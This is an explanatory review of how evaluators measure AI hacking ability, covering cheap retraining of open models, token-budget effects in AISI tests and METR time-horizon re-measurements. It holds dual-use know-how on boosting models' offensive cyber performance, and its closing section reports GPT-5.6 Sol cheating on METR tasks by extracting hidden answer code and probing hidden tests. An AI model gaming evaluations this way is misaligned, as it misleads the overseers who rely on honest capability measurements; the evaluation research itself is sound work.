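In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, most of them at Princeton University, measured how much an attacker could improve an open model on a small budget. They assumed an attacker with a fixed amount of computing and no outside help, such as a stronger model or a person who reads the logs and fixes the prompts. Any gain therefore comes from the model itself. The fixed budget follows an idea in SB 1047, a vetoed Californian bill that would have applied the same rules to a model and to versions of it that others had fine-tuned below a set computing threshold.

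Wei and colleagues argue that hacking suits this kind of improvement because an agent can easily recognise its successes and learn from them. The attacker has five options:

- repeat the task
- allow more rounds of commands in each attempt
- have the model revise its own prompt after a failure
- have the model redesign its scaffold
- retrain the model on its own successful runs.

Only the last of these requires the weights.

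The team ran Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model with 32 billion parameters, in a scaffold from New York University. They divided the 90 usable tasks in InterCode-CTF, the high-school benchmark, into 54 practice and 36 test tasks of similar difficulty. Given one attempt of up to 20 rounds per task, the starting agent solved 58% of the test tasks.

Wei and colleagues report an improvement of more than 40% within a budget of eight hours on an H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, which cost less than $36. This gain is relative, so the score rose by about 23 percentage points, from 58% to roughly 81%, or about eight more tasks out of 36.

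The study also lists how many tasks the agent failed under each option, which gives the following averages:

| Version of the agent | Tasks solved, out of 36 | Requires the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent, one attempt | 19.8 to 20.9 | no |
| 30 rounds instead of 20, one attempt | 20.9 | no |
| Redesigned scaffold, one attempt | 22.8 | no |
| Ten attempts with the same prompt | 29.0 | no |
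| Ten attempts, with the prompt revised after each failure | 29.3 | no |
| Retrained model, one attempt | 19.2 | yes |

The starting agent has two figures because the study averages its runs in two ways.

Wei and colleagues rate prompt revision as the riskiest option. Its lead over plain repetition stayed below one task through the first ten attempts and was about 0.3 of a task at the tenth. A customer of a hosted model could use either method, so the 40% figure is mostly evidence about repeated attempts. For these methods, having the weights mainly lets an attacker work unobserved and without filters.

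The evidence for retraining is much weaker. The researchers fine-tuned the model on only 33 successful runs. Collecting the runs, training the model and testing it took about seven of the eight hours. They report that the lightly retrained model beat the original on the test tasks at every number of attempts, but their failure counts show no improvement on a single attempt. With more training, the model's answers became less varied, and it was twice as likely to get stuck repeating one approach.

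One advantage of retraining is that the attacker can do it in advance. If a live system allows only one attempt, the attacker cannot use repetition or prompt revision, the two methods that helped most in this experiment. The attacker could still build a copy of the target and use it to improve the scaffold or retrain the model.

### Retraining with more data

Retraining worked better when researchers used more data. In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned several open models on 486 successful runs by two larger open models on capture-the-flag tasks. The average score of the largest fine-tuned model, Qwen3-32B, rose from 22.0% to 31.9% on three public benchmarks, slightly ahead of both models that had produced the training runs. The team had removed three training tasks that also appeared in the benchmarks.

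*Cyber-Zero* (2025), an earlier project by Zhuo and others, used 9,464 simulated runs, which a language model wrote without running any software. The same Qwen model gained 11.4 points, only 1.5 more than with the 486 real runs.

Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026), at TU Wien in Vienna, achieved a larger gain with a much smaller model. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* describes how they trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters in Linux privilege escalation, in which an attacker who already has an ordinary account on a computer tries to gain full control of it. They first fine-tuned the model on 2,000 successful runs by a larger open model, then used reinforcement learning, in which the model practises and receives a reward each time an automatic check confirms that it has gained control.

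The test had 12 scenarios, each run ten times for up to 20 rounds. The original model succeeded in 40.8% of runs, the fine-tuned version in 79.2% and the final version in 93.3%. Gemma 4 31B, an open model nearly eight times as large that did not have this training, succeeded in 80.8%. The training cost about $121 in computing, not counting the researchers' time or the variants they rejected.

Better prompting alone probably would not have produced most of this gain. Normann and colleagues repeated the test with three prompts, and the original model's score ranged from 22% with the shortest to 42% with the most detailed. The final retrained version scored between 88% and 92% with all three, so retraining added about 50 points to the original model's best result. An evaluator who had used only the shortest prompt would have underestimated the original model by 20 points.

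Two other papers each report how much a model improved with training. *Pen-Strategist* (2026) describes a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that learned by reinforcement learning to plan penetration tests, which are authorised attacks that look for weaknesses. Its score on CTFKnown, a capture-the-flag benchmark, rose from 72.4% to 85.7%. In *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs* (2026), fine-tuning raised an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's total score for writing exploits by 43%, from 6.58 to 9.38. An untuned Qwen3 model about 30 times its size still scored higher, at 12.21.

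| Model | Test | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | InterCode-CTF, 91 tasks | 65.9% | 83.5% | 17.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | NYU CTF Bench, 192 tasks | 4.7% | 10.4% | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | Cybench, 40 tasks | 5.0% | 17.5% | 12.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | Linux privilege escalation, 12 scenarios | 40.8% | 93.3% | 52.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | CTFKnown | 72.4% | 85.7% | 13.3 |

OpenAI's study of gpt-oss suggests that these gains may not carry over to stronger models. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with expert staff and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They used OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning methods to train the 120-billion-parameter version on high-school and university hacking tasks, and kept professional-level tasks for the final test. The trained model still performed worse than OpenAI's o3, which OpenAI had rated below its "High" level of cyber risk.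 The team also tried ordinary fine-tuning and better scaffolding for hacking, though only briefly, and found them "minimally effective".

One likely reason is that gpt-oss had already had extensive reinforcement learning before its release, so there was less left to gain. A developer that has trained its model this thoroughly may need a smaller allowance for retraining than the 52-point gain suggests. But these results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss, so an outside team with a similar budget and no stake in the release would provide a better check.

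### Whether the gains carry over to other tasks

A retrained model may improve only at the kind of task it was trained on, in which case a large gain on one test is weak evidence of better general hacking ability. In the TU Wien experiment, ten of the 12 test scenarios used types of weakness that had appeared in training, but with different programs, passwords or file locations. The final version of the model solved all ten in every run. The researchers had kept one other type out of training, a route to full control through Docker, which runs software in isolated containers. The model solved that scenario in only two of ten runs.

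Gemma 4 31B solved the Docker scenario in every run without special training. Normann and colleagues suggest that their small model knew too little about Docker. If so, retraining mainly teaches a model to use what it already knows, and it may improve a larger model on a wider range of tasks. This remains a guess, because the experiment tested only one small model and one missing type of weakness.

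Further reinforcement learning eventually made the model worse at new practice scenarios. The team tried four ways of rewarding the model, and with each one its success on these scenarios peaked and then fell, in the worst case from 90% to 75%. Its success on the training scenarios stayed high, so an attacker would need a separate set of test scenarios to know when to stop training.

The results of Zhuo and colleagues are more encouraging for an attacker. Their model improved on three benchmarks it had not trained on, and on Cybench, the hardest, it solved seven of 40 tasks, up from two. These were still capture-the-flag tasks of the same general kinds as the training tasks. In *Pen-Strategist*, the training and test tasks differed slightly more, as training in planning penetration tests also improved performance on capture-the-flag tasks. In a separate test, the retrained model solved 17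 challenges, up from 5 and slightly more than GPT-5.

Training that improves a model at some tasks can also make it worse at others. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes a small model built for security work. Reinforcement learning raised its scores on two tests of analysing cyber threats by 5.8 and 9.7 points, but lowered its score on a test of security knowledge from 80.6% to 78.2%. None of these tests involved hacking.

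Narrow gains are a good reason not to add 50 points to every hacking score. But attackers can choose which skills to train, so narrow gains are less reassuring about a particular attack. Privilege escalation is a common step in real intrusions, and at $121 for the final training, an attacker could afford to train for several such steps. Someone would still have to combine those skills into a complete attack, and none of these retraining studies showed that a retrained model can do that. Evaluators of open-weight models should probably set a separate allowance for each skill instead of adding one figure to an overall score.

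### How soon stronger models become open

The models in these retraining experiments were all weaker than the best open models of mid-2026, and all but gpt-oss were fairly small. In July 2026, AISI compared two of the best open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed models. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, they performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

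The lag depends on the test. On 70 of AISI's shorter hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. On the 32-step range "The Last Ones", it got only as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the shorter tasks, but on the range it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was not a leading model for hacking and was seven months older. AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than tasks.

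AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models' abilities because it did not retrain them or do any other special elicitation. If time horizons double every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February 2026, a lag of four to seven months means that closed models' horizons are roughly 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as those of open models. Retraining that doubled or tripled an open model's horizon would bring it about level with closed models released at the same time. None of the retraining studies measured time horizons, so it is unclear whether retraining can do this.

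The lag may also grow. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and AISI does not claim that open models will match them on the same schedule. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July and planned to publish its weights later that month. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), AISI's joint test with the US government's AI testing centre, placed the model well below the newest closed models. Kimi K3 still did better than GLM-5.2, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, and its safeguards did not stop it from helping with exploits.

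Open models also make long runs cheaper. AISI estimates that a 100-million-token run on one of its ranges cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. An attacker could run DeepSeek V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, although it makes less progress per run.

If a developer keeps a model's weights private, defenders have a few months to prepare before people can download and retrain a model of similar ability. Publishing the weights removes that period, and the developer cannot limit access later if someone finds a better way to train the model. Its safety margin therefore has to cover retraining from the day of release.

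## The UK AI Security Institute's tests with larger token budgets

Any customer of a hosted model can pay to run it for longer, whereas retraining usually requires a copy of the model's weights. In March 2026 AISI and Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, published evidence that hacking tests had been stopping the newest models too early. AISI has since measured how much a larger token budget improves results, which models benefit most, and how the budget affects its estimates of progress.

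### The March 2026 study

Token caps on each attempt keep tests affordable and comparable, and according to AISI they hid little of models' ability until late 2025. Many models stopped improving early because they lost track of their work, recovered poorly from mistakes and planned badly over long tasks, so a larger budget mostly made their failures more expensive.

AISI and Irregular each ran part of their own private hacking tests on leading models released by the end of November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt. Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, in each of which the model issues a command and reads the result. AISI added a compaction tool to condense earlier history, and Irregular used a similar method.

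Larger budgets raised the scores of both older and newer models, but the newer ones gained more at high budgets. Recent models made productive use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens as testers usually allow. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. That would be about six of the 71 tasks in AISI's later analysis. A tester who stopped at 10 million tokens would have recorded them as beyond the models' ability.

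AISI says its samples were large enough to show that scores rise with the budget but too small to measure success rates precisely. It also could not say how much of the gain came from the scaffold, including the compaction tool, and how much from the models. But all the models had the same type of scaffold, so the scaffold alone is unlikely to explain why newer models gained more than older ones.

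### What each doubling adds

The success rates followed a simple pattern. Each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points. If s₀ is the success rate at a starting budget B₀, and b is the gain per doubling, the success rate at budget B is roughly

s₀ + b × log₂(B / B₀).

AISI's hypothetical model goes from 5% to 30% when its budget rises from 2 million to 50 million tokens. The budget grows 25-fold, or about 4.6 doublings, so the average gain is about 5.4 percentage points per doubling.

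Further gains soon require very large token budgets. To reach 50%, the hypothetical model would need another 3.7 doublings, or about 660 million tokens per attempt. The formula can also hold only over a middle range of budgets, because for this model it gives a negative success rate below about 1 million tokens and would pass 100% at very large budgets.

The pattern probably arises because tasks differ in how many tokens they need. If a suite has about as many tasks that need 2 to 4 million tokens as tasks that need 20 to 40 million, each doubling brings about the same number of new tasks within budget. The gain per doubling therefore depends partly on which tasks the testers chose. On a suite of short tasks, such as InterCode-CTF, the gains would stop early because nothing would be left to solve.

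### What a success costs

At the 50-million-token limit, AISI spent about $10 per run on average and less than $60 on the most expensive run. Irregular's 1,000-turn runs cost under $1 on average for easier tasks and up to $20 for medium and most hard ones, with a few hard tasks approaching $100. A full test costs much more because it repeats many tasks several times. At $10 per run, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,500 per model.

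Irregular proposed measuring cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If ten attempts cost $10 each and two succeed, the cost per success is $50. This includes the cost of failed attempts, which an attacker would also have to pay for.

AISI and Irregular found that cost per success first falls and then rises as the budget grows. With a very small budget almost nothing succeeds, so the few successes are expensive. With a very large one, much of the money goes to attempts that have already gone irreparably wrong. The same shape follows from the logarithmic pattern. This table applies it to AISI's hypothetical model, assuming that every attempt uses its whole budget:

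| Budget per attempt | Success rate | Tokens spent per success |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 5% | 40 million |
| 4 million | 10% | 39 million |
| 8 million | 16% | 51 million |
| 16 million | 21% | 76 million |
| 32 million | 27% | 121 million |
| 50 million | 30% | 167 million |

Assuming that every attempt uses its full token budget overstates the cost at large budgets, because successful attempts stop early. The lowest cost per success still comes at a budget of a few million tokens.

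AISI suggests that testers look for the budget with the lowest cost per success, to get a good estimate of a model's ability without overspending. That budget is a poor choice for estimating the most a model can do. In the example, a tester who stopped at 4 million tokens would report 10% for a model that reaches 30%. The budget is more useful for predicting what an attacker with many interchangeable targets will do, since they can abandon a difficult target and try the next. An attacker targeting one particular company has reason to keep spending well beyond it.

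### Ten models and 71 tasks

In the follow-up, published in June and July 2026, McFadyen and colleagues analysed results from ten models released between April 2025 and April 2026. Each model had five attempts at each of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Five of the models also attempted AISI's 32-step cyber range, "The Last Ones", with up to 100 million tokens.

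McFadyen and colleagues recorded how many tokens an agent had used when it succeeded, so one long run showed whether it would have succeeded under any smaller cap. An attempt that found a flag after 12 million tokens, for example, counted as a failure at 10 million and a success at 20 million. The agent received feedback on whether it had solved the task but no credit for partial progress.

All ten models were still improving on the 71 tasks at 50 million tokens, so their scores at that budget are lower bounds. However, the researchers set a low bar for "still improving". A model passed if its score rose between 25 and 50 million tokens at a rate of at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. With 355 attempts per model, two more successes in that range would be enough, so some models may have nearly stopped improving.

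Results on the range were more mixed. Three of the five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, stopped improving early, probably because it could not do the next steps however long it ran. The newest, a later version of Claude Mythos Preview, levelled off after completing most of the steps.

An earlier version of Mythos Preview was still improving as its budget reached 100 million tokens, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The model finished the range in three of ten attempts and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. Several older models had 10 or 15 attempts with budgets up to 10 million tokens but only five with 100 million, so their high-budget results are less certain.

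AISI reports that no model finished the range with a budget below 30 million tokens. Even a model that can finish the range in some attempts would therefore have failed every time under the 2.5-million-token cap that AISI uses to compare models over time.

### Why newer models gain more

On the capture-the-flag tasks, newer models did better at the largest budget and improved faster as the budget grew. McFadyen and colleagues measured how much each model gained per tenfold increase in tokens, starting from the budget at which it began to succeed. The rank correlation between this gain and the models' release order was 0.94, where 1 would mean the two orders matched perfectly.

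To find out what had changed, the researchers separated three kinds of improvement. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two of its attempts, a threshold that excludes most lucky successes. Reliability is how often the model succeeds on the tasks within its reach. Efficiency is how many output tokens it needs to solve one of those tasks.

Their statistical model estimates the following changes between the oldest and newest of the ten models on capture-the-flag tasks of average difficulty:

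| Component | Change from oldest to newest model |
|---|---|
| Reach | about 49 percentage points higher |
| Reliability | about 22 percentage points higher |
| Efficiency | about 75% fewer output tokens per solved task |

The last figure is converted from the logarithmic scale McFadyen and colleagues used. Reach and reliability improved most on harder tasks. On some other benchmarks, newer models did not need fewer tokens, so the researchers concluded that reach and reliability explain most of the progress between generations.

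Newer models get more out of a large token budget partly because they can get further through long tasks. An older model may fail a ten-hour task however many tokens it has, because it cannot do one of the steps or gets stuck after a mistake. A newer model may be able to do every step and fail only because its tokens run out. A test with a small token cap would then correctly show that the older model can't do the task, but wrongly suggest the same about the newer one.

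Re-testing an older model with a larger token budget can show how much its original test missed, but it is a poor guide to what a test of a newer model misses. If a model from early 2025 does only slightly better with 50 million tokens, its original token cap was probably adequate. But a tester who kept the same cap for a 2026 model, or added a margin based on the older model's gain, would probably underestimate the newer model's hacking ability.

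Re-testing older models is still useful for other reasons. AISI notes that larger budgets become affordable as the price per token falls. A run that few attackers would have paid for at a model's release may be cheap a year later, so attackers can get more out of the model even if no one improves the scaffold. AISI also found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite, though it has yet to publish the full analysis behind that figure. An old model with a large budget may therefore solve some tasks that its successor fails.

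The best way to use the tokens also changes with newer models. On the five benchmarks outside hacking, McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models gained less from splitting a budget into ten short attempts. If the same is true of hacking, a re-test that relied on many short attempts because they worked for older models could miss what a newer model can do in one long attempt.

### How the budget changes a time horizon

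A time horizon is especially sensitive to the token budget because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI compared the human time for 78 capture-the-flag tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks with the fewest tokens any agent used to solve each one. The token requirement grew roughly as human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens.

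AISI also gives a rule of thumb that a task needs thousands of tokens if it takes a person a minute, millions if it takes an hour and billions if it takes a week. This implies that token use grows faster with task length than it does in AISI's fitted power law, and individual tasks vary a lot, so the relationship is only a rough guide. In Epoch AI's MirrorCode test, which asks agents to rebuild existing software from scratch, one recent model got further than its predecessors by using up to 1 billion tokens on work that AISI says would have taken a human engineer weeks.

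AISI's estimates of the 80% time horizon rose steeply with the budget:

| | 2.5 million tokens | 50 million tokens | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One recent leading model | about 40 minutes | about 4 hours | 6 |
| Current frontier | about 2 hours | about 14 hours | 7 |

Raising the token budget 20-fold extended the horizon six- or sevenfold. That is a large gain, but if the models had failed long tasks only for lack of tokens, the horizon should have grown about 20-fold or more. They probably also failed for other reasons.

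According to The Decoder, Lyptus Research used METR's method with ten professional security experts and found that giving GPT-5.3 Codex five times as many tokens more than tripled its 50% horizon. The gain for each doubling of tokens is slightly larger than in AISI's tests, but the horizons themselves are not directly comparable because the tasks and the required success rate differ.

The measured rate of progress also depends on the token budget. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. At that rate, the high-budget horizon triples each time the low-budget one doubles, so the ratio between them grows by about half. A safety margin for a limited token budget that was large enough for one generation of models may therefore be too small for the next.

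The 14-hour estimate is less reliable than the 4-hour one. In May 2026 AISI wrote that without the 2.5-million-token cap, success rates were so high that it could not calculate time horizons. Even with the cap, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth every time once AISI removed the cap. Models this strong can hardly improve on AISI's tasks. The other model's rise from 40 minutes to 4 hours is within the range the tasks can measure, so it is better evidence of the effect of larger token budgets.

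AISI keeps the small cap for its long-run trend because a small cap leaves room for scores to differ and allows comparison with older models. It acknowledges that the cap and its simple scaffold understate what current models can do. The trend therefore underestimates what an attacker with more money could do.

### Where a larger budget added little

Extra tokens help little on some tests. On SWE-Bench Pro, in which agents fix problems in real software projects, McFadyen and colleagues found that raising the budget from 16 to 30 million tokens added 0.3 percentage points on average. On TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, raising it from 7.3 to 10 million added 1.3 points.

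These figures are weaker evidence against larger budgets than they seem, because both comparisons start at the top of the range that published tests use. AISI reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. Some published SWE-Bench Pro tests stop after 50 turns, which McFadyen and colleagues estimate at about 473,000 tokens. A tester with that limit would probably miss a lot of a model's ability, while one who already allows 16 million tokens would gain little from allowing more.

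The medical benchmark HealthBench is a clearer exception, with scores rising by only 0.3 points between 16,000 and 10 million tokens. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most where an agent can check its work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. A model giving medical advice usually can't do this. If this explanation is right, hacking is one of the areas where tests with small budgets underestimate ability the most.

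#### The joint international test

The best evidence against a general rule for hacking comes from a test of two open models by the UK's AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) calls the models only E and F. The testers ran each model ten times on every task in Cybench and InterCode-CTF, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt, then repeated some of the tests with 5 million.

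The larger budget made almost no difference. Both models reached diminishing returns before 1 million tokens. On Cybench, the harder benchmark, their scores stayed nearly flat at around 10% for Model E and 8% for Model F, although Model F had no 5-million-token results there.

Doubling Model E's token budget barely changed its Cybench score, even though it had run out of tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts. Repetition may explain this. In 55% of Model E's InterCode-CTF attempts, its reasoning at one step was nearly identical to its reasoning at the step before, and in 29% it ran exactly the same command at least three times in a row. Running out of tokens is therefore not enough to show that a model needed more of them. A tester has to look at what the model was doing when it ran out, or test it again with a larger budget.

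Model F failed differently, often giving up long before it reached the token limit. Raising the limit alone would therefore have missed any ability it might have shown if the testers had also made it persist.

Faults in the test environment may also have lowered the scores. The testers searched the records of failed InterCode-CTF attempts for signs of faults, such as missing files and timeouts, and found them in 40% of Model F's failures and 13% of Model E's. After the testers removed the tool for running Python scripts, Model E used about 13 times as many tokens on InterCode-CTF and Model F about 120 times as many, mostly because they had to work around the missing tool. A model in a worse scaffold may therefore need a larger token budget.

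Doubling the budget did not help these two models, but Seah and colleagues warn that it may help more capable ones. Later results on the same benchmark support the warning.

#### The July 2026 cost study

In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) ran several newer models on 39 Cybench tasks, with three attempts per task. They capped most attempts at $2.10 in model fees, then used the records to count how many tasks each model would have solved with a cap of $0.80.

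| Model | Stopped at $0.80 | Full run | Gain in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% | 18.8 | 10.3 to 29.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% | 10.3 | 4.3 to 17.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% | 2.6 | 0 to 6.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 43.9% | 43.9% | 0 | 0 |

The gains varied widely. GPT-5.5 gained little because it had already solved nearly everything by $0.80. DeepSeek V4 Pro was capped at $0.75, so its run could not have shown a gain above $0.80. Neither small gain is evidence that extra spending fails to help a model that still has tasks to solve.

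Going from $0.80 to $2.10 is about 1.4 doublings, so Opus 4.8 gained about 13 points per doubling of spending and DeepSeek V4 Flash about 7, compared with 5.4 in AISI's hypothetical example. The comparison is rough because the intervals are wide and dollars are not the same as tokens, but it suggests that a strong model in the middle of its range can gain considerably more per doubling than the hypothetical model. These gains may be slightly too high because the agents did not know their budgets, and an agent that knew it would have to stop at $0.80 might have worked faster.

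DeepSeek V4 Flash's cost per success also rose while its ability was still improving. Its total spending divided by its successful attempts was about 34 cents at the $0.80 cap and 48 cents at the full cap. The 12 extra successes cost about $1.54 each, which is still cheap for anyone with a valuable target. A tester who had stopped at the $0.80 cap would have missed 10 points.

These scores also help explain why the median model in Milner and colleagues' study recovered only 36% of the Cybench flags with a $3 limit. Both studies tested GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, and Kassianik and colleagues got far higher scores from them with a smaller limit. The low median is therefore more likely due to the scaffold than to the spending cap.

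Refusals changed some scores far more than the budget did. GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model, scored 9.4% on Cybench and refused in 106 of its 117 attempts. After the researchers' account passed an OpenAI verification check, the same model scored 87.2%. The runs took place on different dates, and OpenAI may have made other changes between them, so the check may not explain the whole rise. Claude Fable 5 refused every attempt and scored zero.

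Larger budgets also helped less with defence in this study. Kassianik and colleagues had agents answer 31 questions about security incidents by searching a company's logs. Doubling DeepSeek V4 Flash's spending cap from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score from 73.0% to 73.9%, well within the margin of error. The comparison covered only one model and one public set of questions, and some other models answered about half the questions without any tools, possibly from memory.

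Testers can check whether a budget is large enough by plotting the score against tokens and seeing whether the score is still rising at the cap. AISI now tests leading models at several budgets and is working out how to define the smallest budget that gives an informative result. It is also trying to predict high-budget scores from runs with smaller budgets. Outsiders can seldom make the same check from published results. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 sources for the benchmarks in their study, and 42 gave no token limit. Someone who gets a higher score from a released model often cannot tell whether they improved the elicitation or just let the model run for longer.

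## METR's 2026 re-measurements of released models

METR controls the tasks, budgets and scoring in its own tests, so it can change one of them and see whether a released model does better. In February 2026 it used this control to check a common objection, that its published time horizons may be too low because it runs most models in simple scaffolds of its own. Anthropic and OpenAI have put a lot of work into their coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, which might get much more out of the same models.

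### Claude Code and Codex against METR's scaffolds

METR normally uses one of two scaffolds. The simpler one, ReAct, is the loop of reasoning and acting that Palisade also used. The other, Triframe, uses more computing at each step. One copy of the model suggests a strategy, several others propose actions, several more compare the proposals, and the scaffold carries out the highest-rated one.

Codex is also a simple loop, with a better tool for editing files. Claude Code's main agent can start other agents to search the code or plan the next steps. Both products give the model much longer instructions than METR does, including advice to keep a to-do list on long tasks. Each developer tuned its product for its own models.

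METR had already measured Claude Opus 4.5 in the ReAct scaffold and GPT-5 in Triframe, and preliminary runs suggested that each model did better in that scaffold than in the other. A METR researcher then compared those results with new runs of Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, using the same token budgets (8 million for Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5). The researcher also read transcripts of tasks on which the commercial agents did much worse, to check whether METR's set-up had broken the agents. The scoring code had rejected some correct answers because of extra spaces or line breaks, so the researcher rescored those runs.

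Neither commercial agent had a statistically significant advantage. When METR repeatedly resampled its data and recalculated the horizons, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, essentially a tie. Codex beat Triframe, METR's scaffold, in only 14.5%, so Triframe probably did slightly better with GPT-5. Earlier trials of Claude Code with Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4 had not shown major improvements either.

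METR estimates that the error in a time horizon is usually about a factor of two in each direction. The error is smaller when comparing results on the same tasks, but a tie in this test does not rule out a 20% advantage.

The transcripts suggest that the commercial agents did no better because people mostly use them interactively and check their work as it goes, whereas METR's agents work alone. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering to do more, although there was no user to respond. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code worked through a four-step plan, identified its solution as poor at the last step, and submitted it anyway.

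METR also considered whether it had handicapped the commercial agents. Claude Code's results had not clearly levelled off at 8 million tokens, so the researcher repeated the measurement with 32 million, and the horizon barely changed. Prompting both agents more strongly not to give up early might have helped them moderately. METR did not test OpenAI's version of GPT-5 trained for Codex, but the researcher doubted that it would more than double the horizon. A doubling would still be a considerable gain, equal to about four months of progress at the rate METR has measured since 2023.

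### When the number changes and the model does not

A model's published time horizon can rise later even if nobody has found a better way to use it. In January, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks in its test set from 170 to 228, and the number that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. It also moved its tests to Inspect, software that AISI developed. The estimate for Opus 4.5 rose 11%, from 289 minutes to 320, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose 55%, from 138 minutes to 214. The estimates for two older versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%.

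METR attributes the changes in its estimates mainly to the new tasks and to chance variation between runs, and it believes the added tasks differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. GPT-5's 55% increase is therefore weak evidence of a post-release gain, although it equals nearly three months of progress at METR's doubling time of 131 days.

METR checked the effect of the new software separately by running five models on the old tasks in both systems. Opus 4.5's time horizon fell from 289 minutes in the old system to 270 in the new one, so the software change did not cause its later rise. GPT-4o and o3 had significantly higher success rates in the old system, which METR took as evidence that both were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold and its prompts. Comparisons like this can reveal an elicitation gain because the model and the tasks stay the same.

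In March 2026 METR corrected its statistics, and the figures moved again. To calculate a time horizon, METR (2026) fits a curve to each model's results. If t is the time a task takes a skilled human, the curve gives the chance of success as

1 / (1 + (t / h)^β),

where h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). With β = 1 it is a quarter of the 50% horizon, and with β = 0.5 it is a sixteenth. Until March, METR's calculation included a penalty that made every curve slightly too flat. For strong models a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, so removing the penalty cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

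| Estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 2025 | 4.8 hours | 1.8 to 21.1 |
| Old tasks, new software, January 2026 | 4.5 hours | 1.8 to 21.0 |
| New tasks, new software, January 2026 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 |
| METR's data file, October 2026 | about 4.9 hours | 2.7 to 10.4 |

The last row comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which lists the values in the file behind METR's website. After a new task set and a statistical correction, the estimate is almost the same as the original, but the new tasks made it more precise.

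The curve can make an improvement look like a decline. METR altered the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that the model succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, which is strictly better than its real performance. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because a few failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. A better prompt that only stopped careless mistakes on short tasks could therefore lower METR's usual headline figure. Anyone using time horizons to look for elicitation gains should compare both horizons, and preferably the success rates as well.

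A few tasks can matter just as much. Opus 4.6's horizon dropped from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes when METR left out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public. Most of the difference came from a few machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the answers, and Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. Opus 4.6 also does well on other tasks of this type.

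The human times used in the comparison are also uncertain, because METR measures a task's length by the people who completed it and ignores those who tried and failed. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that including the failed human attempts raises models' horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so an estimate of how fast models improve is safer to use than the horizon of one model.

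METR changed its measure again in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents new results for public models. The new version includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A time horizon from this version is not comparable with one from January unless METR runs the same model on both.

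### Cheating

A model can also score higher by cheating. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in ReAct. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, the model's intermediate submissions contained code designed to reveal the hidden tests.

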